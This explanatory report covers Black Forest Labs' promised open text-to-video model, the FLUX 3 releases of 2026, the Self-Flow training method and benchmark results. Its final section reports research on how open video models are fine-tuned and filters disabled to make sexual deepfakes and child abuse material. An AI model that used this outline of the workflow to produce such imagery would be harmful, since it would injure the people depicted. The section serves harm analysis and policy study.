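# Black Forest Labs' plan for a text-to-video model

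## What was promised in August 2024 and what has been released

Black Forest Labs, a German company based in Freiburg, builds generative AI models for images and, since 2026, for video with sound. When it launched on 1 August 2024, it released a family of image models, FLUX.1, and announced that text-to-video would come next, "for All". The company now sells the promised model as FLUX 3 Video, and since 4 August 2026 any paying customer has been able to generate clips with it over the internet. The public cannot download it. A downloadable version, FLUX 3 Dev, has been on the company's launch plan since July 2026, but as of 6 December 2026 there was no sign in the news or the company's announcements that it or any other downloadable video model had been released.

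A text-to-video model generates a video clip from a written description. FLUX 3 Video also does image-to-video, where the clip starts from a given picture or is guided by one. Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Open weights are weights that anyone may download, though the licence may still prohibit some uses, such as commercial ones. With API access, the weights stay on the servers of the company or one of its partners, and the customer sends in a description, gets back a clip and usually pays per use.

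The difference matters partly because of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a drawing style or a particular person's face. It can therefore be used to make deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio that show a real person doing or saying something they never did. A company can refuse requests sent to its own servers, but it can't do so when people run the model on their own computers.

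### The founders' earlier video model and the three tiers of FLUX.1

The founders had helped release an open video model before. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser were among the creators of Stable Diffusion, the open image generator released in 2022, and then worked at Stability AI, the company behind it. Stable Video Diffusion dates from that period and came out in November 2023. *Text to Video*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, described it as Rombach and Blattmann's "latest open-source generative video model". Rombach, now chief executive of Black Forest Labs, also co-authored the paper on it, according to *Out of the Black Forest*. The new company listed the model among its team's achievements on launch day, which gave readers a precedent for its promise of a video model "for All".

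In its launch post, Black Forest Labs (2024) announced three versions of FLUX.1 with different terms of access. It offered the best one, FLUX.1 [pro], only through its API and two partner platforms. It put the weights of FLUX.1 [dev] online for non-commercial use. The fastest version, FLUX.1 [schnell] (German for "fast"), is under an Apache 2.0 licence, which also allows commercial use.

All three models have 12 billion parameters. Technically, they differ mainly in how many steps they take to produce a picture, as Anjney Midha explained in a Stanford lecture with Blattmann, published as CS 153's *Frontier Systems* (2026). Midha, who led Andreessen Horowitz's investment in the company and is therefore not a neutral source, also described the commercial logic. He said hobbyists and developers got a quick model to run locally, companies that wanted quality without customization paid for the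 API, and anyone who wanted to earn money with [dev] had to buy a licence. Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API* thought this looked like "a potentially workable business model".

### What the August 2024 passage commits the company to

The promise is one short paragraph near the end of the launch post, under the heading "Up Next: SOTA Text-to-Video for All". SOTA stands for "state of the art", meaning as good as the best existing systems. The German technology outlet heise online took it for the model's name, writing in its report on the launch, *Black Forest Labs*, that the model would "apparently be called SOTA".

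Black Forest Labs was more careful in the paragraph itself than in the heading, describing the FLUX.1 image models as a foundation for an "upcoming suite of competitive generative text-to-video systems". A system can be competitive without matching the leader, as a state-of-the-art one must, and the company never said which standard it meant to meet. It also said the video models would allow "precise creation and editing at high definition and unprecedented speed", but gave no resolution, speed figure or rival for comparison. The paragraph gives no date beyond the word "upcoming" and doesn't mention weights or licences, although the same post covers both in detail for the image models.

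That leaves "for All", which could mean that anyone can use the video model or that anyone can download it.

The company's general statements of purpose fit the first meaning well. It wanted to bring the benefits of its models "to everyone" and to make its technology accessible to "the broadest audience possible", and it evidently saw no conflict between that aim and offering its best image model only through an API. OpenAI had unveiled its own video generator, Sora, about six months earlier, but heise online noted that only selected testers had access to it. By comparison, a video model that any customer could pay to use would already have been a model for all.

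The company's reasons for wanting wide access support the second meaning. Black Forest Labs called it a "core belief" that widely accessible models help researchers to innovate and "increase transparency, which is essential for trust". An API does little for transparency because customers see only the clips. Researchers who want to examine how a model works need its weights. The word "suite" is weaker evidence for the same meaning. The company also used it for FLUX.1, and two of the three models in that suite were downloadable on the first day.

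On the day of the launch, the investors Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Investing in Black Forest Labs* that the company was committed to "continuing the open weights approach that made Stable Diffusion so impactful". They said it would sell API access and custom services, and release its "core models with permissive licenses". This is the clearest statement on open weights from anyone close to the company that summer, but it comes from a shareholder and refers to core models in general, without mentioning a video model.

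The passage therefore commits the company only to the weaker meaning, though the founders' record made it reasonable to expect the stronger one. The company kept its promise in the weaker sense on 4 August 2026, at least as far as access goes, but has not yet kept it in the stronger sense.

### Two years of image models

For a few weeks, a video model seemed close. A teaser clip was circulating on X by 6 August 2024. The only trace of it is a post praising how the character, clothes and style stayed the same between cuts, reproduced in TeleprompterPAD's *Black Forest Labs Teases REVOLUTIONARY AI Video Model*. If the clip was genuine, the company had some kind of video system running that summer, but a few selected seconds are weak evidence of how finished it was. VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion creators launch Black Forest Labs* described text-to-video as the company's next frontier. On 16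 August, Andreessen Horowitz published a podcast with all three founders, *The Researcher to Founder Journey, and the Power of Open Models*, and introduced them as building "state-of-the-art image and video models".

Black Forest Labs then released more image models. FLUX1.1 [pro] followed on 3 October 2024 and was six times faster than its predecessor. In mid-2025 the company released FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits existing images according to instructions, and in June it released an open-weight version, as AlternativeTo's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* recorded. FLUX.2 followed in November 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry lists its [dev] version as a gated download under a non-commercial licence, so users must request access before downloading it.

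After Blattmann spoke at the RAAIS conference in 2025, Air Street Press' *The frontiers of pixel generation* still gave the company's mission as building frontier models for text-to-image and text-to-video. When it announced a $300 million funding round on 1 December 2025, Black Forest Labs (2025) instead spoke of "visual intelligence" and "multimodal systems", which handle several kinds of data at once. Rombach, quoted in BriefGlance's *Beyond Pixels*, talked of models that "unify perception, generation, and reasoning".

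In 2024, Black Forest Labs planned to build video systems on top of its FLUX.1 image models. According to the company's *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026), it instead trained FLUX 3 on images, video and audio together from the beginning. The method behind that joint training, Self-Flow, appeared in March 2026. It is not known how far a FLUX.1-based video model progressed or when the company dropped it. The July 2026 announcement of FLUX 3 does not mention the 2024 promise.

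Black Forest Labs seems never to have explained in public why the video model it billed as "Up Next" took so long and came after several other releases. Blattmann came closest in the Stanford lecture, but he explained only the image models of 2024 and 2025. He said the company started with images because its founders had years of experience with image generation, knew how to train a leading model, and saw an obvious gap, since the image models of the day still could not reliably draw a hand with five fingers. FLUX.1 took them about three months. They then noticed that many users were fine-tuning it to keep one character looking the same across many pictures, took this as a demand for editing, and built Kontext. Midha added that a small team with less data than the big laboratories has to start somewhere.

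Cost is a plausible reason for the delay. Under the subheading "Video is the hard part", Black Forest Labs wrote that video prediction accounted for over 95% of the total compute costs of training FLUX 3. The company gave this figure to explain how the model learns about motion and weight, and never offered it as a reason for the delay. It had $31 million in seed money when it promised the video model in August 2024, and more than $450 million in total funding by December 2025. The seed money may well have been too little to build a competitive video model.

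### FLUX 3 from July to December 2026

Black Forest Labs released the video model on 23 July 2026, 721 days after promising it, at first only in early access. Anyone could apply, but the company decided whom to let in. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3* called it the company's first public video generation model and named the design platform Canva and the photo app Picsart among the firms already testing it.

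General sale began on 4 August, day 733. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1* (2026) describes a model that generates clips of up to 20 seconds with sound, at 720p or upscaled to 1080p. Customers can start from text or a picture, specify frames that the clip should pass through, or supply up to four seconds of existing footage for the model to continue. The post's full title ends in "Generation", and its list of features does not include general editing of existing footage. The 2024 passage had promised "creation and editing", so the editing part was still outstanding on that day.

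All the autumn releases were for still images. gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) reported the launch of FLUX 3 Image on 2 October and expected open weights within weeks. They came on 15 October with Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), a smaller model of 5.6 billion parameters that runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The company says that Klein builds on what FLUX 3 learned from video and audio, but Klein produces only images. A week later, Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) noted that video generation had been on the company's roadmap from the start. The newest release, Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), came on 3 December and is also for images.

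| Model | What it produces | Access as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Video | Video with audio | API, on general sale since 4 August; private access to the weights on the launch plan |
| FLUX 3 Action and FLUX-mimic | Robot actions | Selected research and commercial partners |
| FLUX 3 Image | Images | Launched by 2 October; API and private access to the weights on the launch plan |
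| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Images | Open weights and API since 15 October |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | Images | API since 3 December; companies can license FLUX weights |
| FLUX 3 Dev | Video, audio, images and actions | Announced as open weights; no release found |

In the launch plan, "private weight access" means that a business signs a contract with Black Forest Labs and receives the weights to run or fine-tune on its own machines. Unlike open weights, these weights are not available for the public to download.

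The commitment to open video weights therefore rests on FLUX 3 Dev. *FLUX 3*, Black Forest Labs' announcement of 23 July, lists it last of the four items in the launch plan and describes it as open-weight access to a "multimodal backbone", a single model that can generate video, sound and still images and predict actions, such as a robot's next movements. This is far more definite than anything in the 2024 passage, since it mentions both open weights and video. As VentureBeat pointed out, it is also broader than the earlier Dev releases, which covered only images. Klein does not fulfil the commitment, because it is an image model and does not generate video or sound or predict actions.

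Black Forest Labs said little about the order of release. It wrote that each capability would follow an early access phase "for ensuring smooth rollout, collecting feedback and rigorous safety-testing". That applies to all four items, so it doesn't explain why the open weights come last. Safety may well be part of the reason, since nobody can recall weights once they are public, and the company may also want to earn money from the API first, but both are guesses.

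The launch plan gave a timetable of "the next few weeks and months", and according to VentureBeat, the company said open-weight versions would arrive "later this year". At that point, it had not announced a licence, parameter count or hardware requirements for FLUX 3 Dev. If "later this year" covers the video weights as well as Klein, the deadline for releasing them is 31 December 2026.

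## How the video model works and how good it is

Everything in the FLUX 3 launch plan, including the video generator and the promised FLUX 3 Dev, builds on a single model. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into data such as a video clip. Black Forest Labs has published little about FLUX 3 itself, but says it scaled up Self-Flow, its own extension of flow matching. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026) explains Self-Flow with equations and small-scale experiments.

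### Flow matching

Raw video contains too many pixels to process directly, so a separate network called an autoencoder compresses it first. For their video experiments, Chefer and colleagues used the autoencoder from Wan2.2, an open video model from Alibaba. This autoencoder turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames (3,072 colour values) into 48 numbers, which together are called a token. A clip of 45 frames at 192p, a very low resolution, becomes about 3,000 tokens. The video model works only with tokens, and the autoencoder converts its output back into pixels.

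Training starts with the tokens of a real clip, x_0, and an equal amount of random noise, x_1. The training program picks a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean clip, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, it moves along a straight line with constant velocity x_1 − x_0. The network receives the mixture, t and a caption, and predicts this velocity. The training loss L_gen is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over many clips.

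Suppose a clip is a single number, x_0 = 2, and the noise is x_1 = −1. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. If the network predicts this velocity correctly, it can be used to remove the noise and return to t = 0 by subtracting 0.25 × (−3) from 1.25, which gives 2.

When generating a new clip, the model has no original to recover, so it starts from pure noise at t = 1. It predicts a velocity, takes a small step back toward a clean clip, and repeats the process. Chefer and colleagues used 50 steps in their tests. A single jump would produce a blur, because many different clips could lie behind the same noise, and the network minimizes its squared error by predicting the average of their velocities. With each small step, fewer clips remain plausible and the prediction becomes more specific.

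### What Self-Flow adds

Ordinary flow matching applies the same amount of noise to every token, so the network can often clean up a token from its immediate neighbours without learning much about what the scene contains. Video makes this worse because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the network can copy from one to the next. A common remedy is to train the network's internal features to resemble those of a separate image-recognition network, such as DINOv2, but Self-Flow doesn't use an outside network.

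For each clip, the training program draws two noise levels, for example 0.8 and 0.3. It applies one to a random 10% of the tokens and the other to the rest. The network being trained, the student, receives this unevenly noised clip. A second network, the teacher, receives the same clip with every token at the lower level, 0.3. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. After each training step, its weights become a weighted average of its old weights (99.99%) and the student's (0.01%).

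The student still has to predict the velocity. In addition, its features about a third of the way through the network have to match the teacher's features about two thirds of the way through. The combined loss is

L = L_gen + γ L_rep

where L_rep is lowest when the two sets of features point in the same direction, and γ, which Chefer and colleagues set to 0.8, determines how much the matching counts. Since the teacher works from a cleaner clip, the student can only match it by using the cleaner tokens to work out what the noisier ones contain.

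The teacher adds computation to each training step, because the clip has to pass through a second network. The matching task and the uneven noise both seem worth having, at least for still images. When Chefer and colleagues removed the matching task from an image model, its error score rose by more than 4 points, and when they removed the uneven noise, it rose by more than 1. They did not repeat these tests on video, so their explanation that Self-Flow discourages copying between frames is still a hypothesis.

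### The video experiment

To test the method on video, Chefer and colleagues trained the same network of about 625 million parameters in six ways. They trained each version for 600,000 steps on the company's research set of 6 million videos, chosen for their motion. They set aside another 5,000 videos for evaluation.

They measured quality with the Fréchet video distance (FVD). A video-recognition network converts real and generated clips into lists of features, and FVD measures how far apart the two collections are, so lower is better. With only one feature, this would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) does the same with individual frames and an image-recognition network, so it captures how the frames look but not the motion between them.

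| Training method | FVD | FID per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Flow | 47.81 | 8.92 |
| Matching to DINOv2 (images) | 49.59 | 9.39 |
| SRA (matching to the model's own later layers) | 49.75 | 9.02 |
| Ordinary flow matching | 50.95 | 9.28 |
| Matching to Depth Anything 3 (depth) | 51.52 | 9.85 |
| Matching to V-JEPA 2 (video) | 53.55 | 9.91 |

Self-Flow came first on both measures, but its lead over ordinary flow matching was modest, about 6% for FVD and 4% for FID. More surprisingly, matching the model's features to those of V-JEPA 2, a network that specializes in video, came last, with worse results than using no outside network.

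Another experiment in the paper is closer to FLUX 3, which also learns from several kinds of data. Chefer and colleagues trained one network on images, video and audio, with separate input and output layers for each and all other weights shared. They tried five ways of weighting the three, and Self-Flow beat ordinary flow matching on all six quality measures every time. With the emphasis on video, Self-Flow lowered FVD from 62.7 to 58. That is still worse than the video-only model's 47.81, and the researchers note that the three kinds of data have to share the network's capacity. But when they then taught the model to generate video and matching sound together from a first frame, it produced better video than a model that had first been trained on video alone.

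The largest model in the paper has 4 billion parameters, and Chefer and colleagues show only sample outputs from it. In their scaling tests, which used only images and models of up to 1 billion parameters, the advantage of Self-Flow grew with model size. It is unknown how large FLUX 3 is or whether the advantage kept growing up to that size. Black Forest Labs did not disclose a parameter count at launch, according to *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a community summary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which lists the training data as tens of millions of hours of general video. The July announcement also leaves out the autoencoder, the number of generation steps and the sources of the videos, though the company promises more technical details.

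Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Overview*, its product documentation as of November 2026, lists FLUX 3 Action, a relative of the video model, with 7 billion parameters and open weights. This is wider access than the launch plan's "selected research and commercial partners". FLUX 3 Action takes camera images and an instruction and predicts a robot's next movements along with about two seconds of video. Although it is downloadable and outputs some video, it is not the general video generator promised as FLUX 3 Dev.

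### Functions, editing and resolution

A clip from FLUX 3 Video lasts at least 5 seconds, runs at 24 frames per second and can contain several shots from different camera angles. Characters can speak with matching lip movements, in more than 14 languages according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available*.

Customers can specify up to ten keyframes, which are pictures that the clip has to pass through. For example, a picture assigned to frame 96 appears four seconds into the clip, according to fal, a platform that hosts AI models and sells access to them. When the model extends existing footage, it continues the movement, the camera work and any dialogue.

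The model also has a draft mode that returns a quick preview. If the customer likes it, the model renders the same shot again at full quality. The customer can't change the description between the two steps, so the draft determines the clip's content.

By November 2026, Black Forest Labs also offered the video editing it had promised in 2024, through a separate tool called FLUX Video Edit [fast], which edits existing clips according to written instructions. The company also kept its promise of high definition, in the usual sense of the term, since the model generates 720p video. An upsampler can enlarge the finished clip to higher resolutions, now up to 4K. The company still called FLUX 3 a preview model in its documentation and had not yet released a mode that takes images and videos as general references.

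### Speed and price

The model that Black Forest Labs put on sale does not have "unprecedented speed". OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to AI models, showed a median wait of 142 seconds per clip on its *FLUX 3 Video* page in November 2026, or 3.6 seconds of video per minute of waiting. fal's *FLUX 3 Max video generator* (2026) gives a similar average of 126 seconds for a ten-second clip. In the same comparison, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 took 47 seconds and MiniMax H3, an open-weight model from China, took 83. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 were slower than FLUX 3, at 180 and 278 seconds.

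FLUX 3 Max, a version of FLUX 3 from Black Forest Labs' partner fal, comes much closer to the promise, though it arrived more than two years later. fal made it in October 2026 by training FLUX 3 further with Black Forest Labs and by changing how the model runs on fal's servers. By fal's own measurements, it generates a ten-second clip in 12.45 seconds, which is about ten times faster than the original and nearly as fast as playback.

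On fal, the original FLUX 3 costs $0.17 per second of video at 720p and $0.29 at 1080p. Continuing existing footage costs more, at $0.41 and $0.53 per second. Drafts cost $0.06 per second, so a customer who makes five ten-second drafts and finishes one at 1080p pays $5.90, compared with $14.50 for five full renders at that resolution. FLUX 3 Max has a list price of $0.17 per second at 720p, and a half-price introductory offer ended on 21 November.

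### The company's own quality tests

In July 2026, Black Forest Labs published the results of a test in which people compared ten-second text-to-video clips from FLUX 3 with clips from rival models. The share of comparisons FLUX 3 won against each rival is easier to compare with later rankings when converted to Elo points, which are also used to rate chess players. If viewers prefer one model in a share p of comparisons, its lead is 400 log10(p / (1 − p)) points.

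| Rival | Preferred FLUX 3 | Elo lead of FLUX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Luma Ray 3.2 | 93% | 449 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 77% | 210 |
| Grok Imagine Video | up to 69% | 139 |
| Kling v3 Pro | 60% | 70 |
| Happy Horse v1 | 59% | 63 |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 57% | 49 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 52% | 14 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 52% | 14 |

The leads over Luma and Runway are too large to be due to chance in any reasonably sized test. The 52% results could be, since the margin of error excludes a tie only after about 2,400 comparisons, and the company did not say how many it had made. It called the results preliminary, and VentureBeat reported that the full methodology would follow later.

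When the model went on general sale in August, Black Forest Labs published a new internal evaluation of what it said was an improved version. FLUX 3 led in text-to-video with an Elo score of 1135 and tied with Seedance 2.0 in image-to-video. The company concluded that it had reached the state of the art in both. An Elo score is relative to the other models in the same test, so the 1135 cannot be compared with scores from other rankings.

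### Independent rankings

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, from a company that benchmarks AI models, ranks image-to-video with sound. Screened evaluators see two clips made from the same picture, without knowing which models produced them, and choose the better one. The scale sets Kling 3.0 Pro at 1000. These were the scores in late October 2026:

| Model | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
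| MiniMax H3 | 1140 | 1124–1156 |
| FLUX 3 Max | 1138 | 1123–1153 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1138 | 1121–1155 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1132 | 1115–1149 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1127 | 1111–1143 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | 1125 | 1108–1142 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1121 | 1103–1139 |
| FLUX 3 | 1086 | 1070–1102 |

The original FLUX 3 was eighth, clearly behind the seven models above it. Its 86-point lead over Kling fits the company's July result reasonably well, even though that test covered text-to-video. FLUX 3 tied with Seedance 2.0 in August, but here it trails by 35 points, which means evaluators would choose Seedance 2.0 about 55% of the time. FLUX 3 Max is in a leading group whose scores are too close to rank. fal's further training therefore improved the model's scores as well as its speed.

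FLUX 3 did better in text-to-video, the task named in the 2024 promise. In September 2026 it was fourth on Arena's *Text to Video* leaderboard, which ranks models by public vote, with 1494 points, give or take 17. A Google model led with 1515. Given the margins of error, Arena placed FLUX 3 anywhere from first to seventh. The company could then fairly call it state of the art in text-to-video, but not the clear leader its own August test had suggested.

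Rankings like these average over many kinds of clips, which hides specific weaknesses. OpenRouter also compares models on individual prompts. FLUX 3 tied for first out of 28 on two prompts, one for five candles going out in order and the other for a woman passing behind a pillar and reappearing in the same clothes. It tied for 24th on a prompt for a ball bouncing down an escalator that was moving up, and for 22nd on one for a busy square where everyone stands perfectly still. A few prompts are weak evidence, but both failures involve scenes contrary to what ordinary footage shows.

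### Rival models with open weights

FLUX 3 Dev will face stronger competition than its makers could have expected in early summer. In June 2026, LTX-2.3 Fast, from the Israeli company Lightricks, was the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with 976 points. Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 shared first place with 1211 points, which means viewers would choose either one over LTX-2.3 Fast about four times out of five. LTX-2.3 Fast also trailed Kling 3.0 Pro by 117 points.

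MiniMax H3 came out in July and reversed that last comparison. In late November, it had 1159 points in Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking, *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, 159 more than Kling 3.0 Pro. Pika H3 Flex had 1124 and the newest LTX models about 939. In its image-to-video ranking, *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, MiniMax H3 had 1133 points, Hyperflow H3 1120 and the best LTX model 912.

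These newer rankings use a demanding set of 1,000 prompts and never upscale the clips that models deliver, according to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Such upscaling therefore cannot explain the lead of MiniMax H3, which competes at 768p.

Anyone can already download MiniMax H3, a video model roughly as good as the one Black Forest Labs sells through its API. H3 was 54 points ahead of the original FLUX 3 in the October image-to-video ranking, but 32 points behind it in Arena's text-to-video votes. If FLUX 3 Dev matches the original FLUX 3, it will be among the best open-weight video models, but not clearly the best.

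## How open video models are used for deepfakes

The best-documented abuse of open video models is sexual. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexual material of a real person, made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of children or shows them in sexual poses. Both terms include synthetic images and videos. Fraudsters and political propagandists also use deepfakes, but there is much less evidence about which models they use.

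### From published weights to abuse

When people run a video model on their own computers, its developer cannot check their requests and clips or block those who abuse it. The developer can ship a filter with the model, but users can switch the filter off.

The downloaded model may still be poor at making sexual deepfakes. Its developer may have kept sexual material out of the training data, and the model won't be able to accurately depict most private individuals. Fine-tuning can overcome both obstacles. Someone with technical skill fine-tunes the model on sexual content or pictures of one person and shares the resulting variant online. Other people can then use it without repeating that work, and some build websites where a customer only has to upload a photograph and click a button.

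Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a similar division of labour on the anonymous forum 4chan. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected posts from a section where people upload a photograph and ask more skilled users to sexualize it. They counted 15,902 sexual deepfake images and 8,203 videos. For the video count, they checked a sample of 200, found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and counted all the unchecked videos as such. A small group of users kept the exchange going, and the most active of them produced 780 items.

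### What video adds to still images

People could use several functions of FLUX 3 Video to make deepfakes. There is no documented case of this, and FLUX 3 Dev is not out yet, so the points about FLUX 3 below are inferences about a future open release.

Image-to-video models can put a person into a moving scene using a single photograph. Teaching an image model someone's face used to take about 20 clear photographs, which made celebrities the easiest targets. Of the deepfakes Cui and colleagues studied on 4chan, 60% of the videos and 53% of the images showed people who were not celebrities. They counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, so most of the people in the videos were private individuals. FLUX 3 Video can also start from a photograph.

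FLUX 3 Video generates lip-synced speech, so a deepfake made with it could show its target saying something as well as doing something. The model can't yet take a separate voice recording as a reference, but Black Forest Labs plans to add this.

The continuation function extends the sound of existing footage along with the picture, so it could already reproduce a voice to some extent. Someone could extend a genuine recording of a politician with a statement the politician never made. The opening seconds would be authentic, and viewers who recognized them might trust the rest.

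### The models behind sexual deepfakes

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated which open video models people use for sexual content. They began with ten model families on Hugging Face that each had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. Then they looked through more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but they had no way to count anything on most of them. They chose six forums on Reddit (three general and three sexual), the model-sharing platform Civitai, and a site that archives models from Civitai.

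On these sites, they searched for each model's name and counted the hits. From the counts, they calculated each model's share of the sexual and the non-sexual results. These are the figures for the four models they singled out, and for Mochi 1 as a contrast:

| Model | General Reddit forums | Sexual Reddit forums | Non-sexual variants | Sexual variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 62.0% |
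| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4% | 0.2% | 13.6% | 0.7% |

Wan's share of the hits in the sexual forums was 2.5 times its share in the general ones. The researchers also counted videos on Civitai, where Wan dominated both categories, with 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others. They concluded that people use all four models disproportionately for sexual content. The evidence is much stronger for Wan than for the other three models. Wan's share of sexual content was larger than its share of non-sexual content in all three counts, while this was true of each of the others in only one.

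Stable Video Diffusion, the earlier model by Black Forest Labs' founders, had the largest share of hits in the sexual forums almost two years after its release.

The figures cover sexual content in general, including legal and consensual material. For legal and ethical reasons, Kamachee and colleagues did not search for NCII itself. They assumed that people make it with the same models they use for other sexual content. Cui and colleagues' findings support this assumption, at least for Wan. They ran frames from the 4chan videos through a commercial detector that estimates which model produced them, and it attributed 66.5% to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo. Such detectors make mistakes, but probably not enough to explain a lead that large.

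In the 4chan study, the detector attributed 15.3% of the fully synthetic images to Flux, Black Forest Labs' line of image models. The researchers also followed links to 4,216 shared model variants. Flux was the base of 29.5% of them, second only to Stability AI's SDXL with 35.9%. Publishers explicitly described 1,451 of the 4,216 variants as sexual, and 864 of those imitate a particular person, almost always a female celebrity.

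### The parallel with 2022 and the question of responsibility

Kamachee and colleagues see video models repeating what happened with image generators in 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 that April through its own servers and filtered the training data, the requests and the results. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of individuals on a large scale. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on web data that contained pornography and some CSAM. Its safety filter was easy to turn off. Within weeks, a new fine-tuning method let users teach the model a person's appearance from three to five pictures, and communities formed around sexual variants of the model.

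Reports of abuse then rose steeply. The CyberTipline, the American reporting service for child sexual exploitation, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. It received more than 400,000 AI-linked reports in 2025 (EconoTimes, *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*). These statistics are rough because the reports are tips, and many don't establish what part AI played.

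Kamachee and colleagues conclude from this history that a developer is partly responsible for the abuse if it trains a realistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual content, doesn't add sufficient safeguards afterwards, and then publishes the weights. Such a developer "foreseeably" contributes to harm that it could have reduced. They also conclude that hosting platforms amplify the harm if they don't look for and remove models designed for abuse.

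The argument about developers depends on the claim that safeguards would have made a difference, which the video data cannot show. Most of the ten developers published little or nothing about their precautions, so the researchers couldn't compare careful companies with careless ones. The evidence about hosting platforms is more direct. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies. In response, users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

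Kamachee and colleagues value open weights for safety research and for spreading power more widely. They argue for safer releases rather than a ban, and they do not conclude that open weights do more harm than good.

### Child sexual abuse videos

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organization that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, IWF analysts identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. IWF (2025) had reported 1,286 for the first half of 2025, so most of that year's videos were identified in the second half.

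AI videos were still only about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos that the IWF assessed in 2025, but they tend to be more severe. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* puts 65% of them in Category A, the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of the videos made without AI.

These counts depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they don't measure how much material exists. The IWF also doesn't record which models offenders use. It says only that the spread of open-source video models in 2025 "may also have contributed" to the rise, though its analysts say these models became popular with offenders immediately.

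Other IWF figures suggest that many offenders switched from images to video. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. Since there were thousands more videos, the number of still images must have fallen, from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

The number of still images has since risen again. The IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), about 40% more than in all of 2025. The new figures don't include videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). In the same six months, British children also sent in 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these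 fakes may come from ordinary image editing, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

### Abuse through hosted services

Abusers don't always need a model's weights, because they can sometimes use a service built on the model. In August 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI added Black Forest Labs' image model FLUX.1 to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. xAI placed few limits on requests, and users soon posted fake pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other public figures, often in offensive scenes.

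A far worse episode began in late December 2025, after xAI had replaced FLUX.1 with its own image model. People used Grok's image editing function to make sexualized pictures of real people. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is more than a hundred times the number of images and videos they found on 4chan in 41 days, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an estimate of everything Grok generated and the second is a count of posts in one section of a forum.

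Before that episode, Kamachee and colleagues also checked Grok's video generator, which allows some sexual content. It accounted for 12.7% of the hits in the sexual Reddit forums but a larger share of those in the general forums.

A careless company can therefore enable more abuse in two weeks than a forum full of people with open models. Unlike the developer of an open model, the company can also stop the abuse. X limited some of the images after a public backlash.

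### Fraud, political videos and detection

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The case predates Wan, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. Nobody seems to have counted how many fraudulent or political deepfakes come from open models, so the figures on sexual content may not apply to them.

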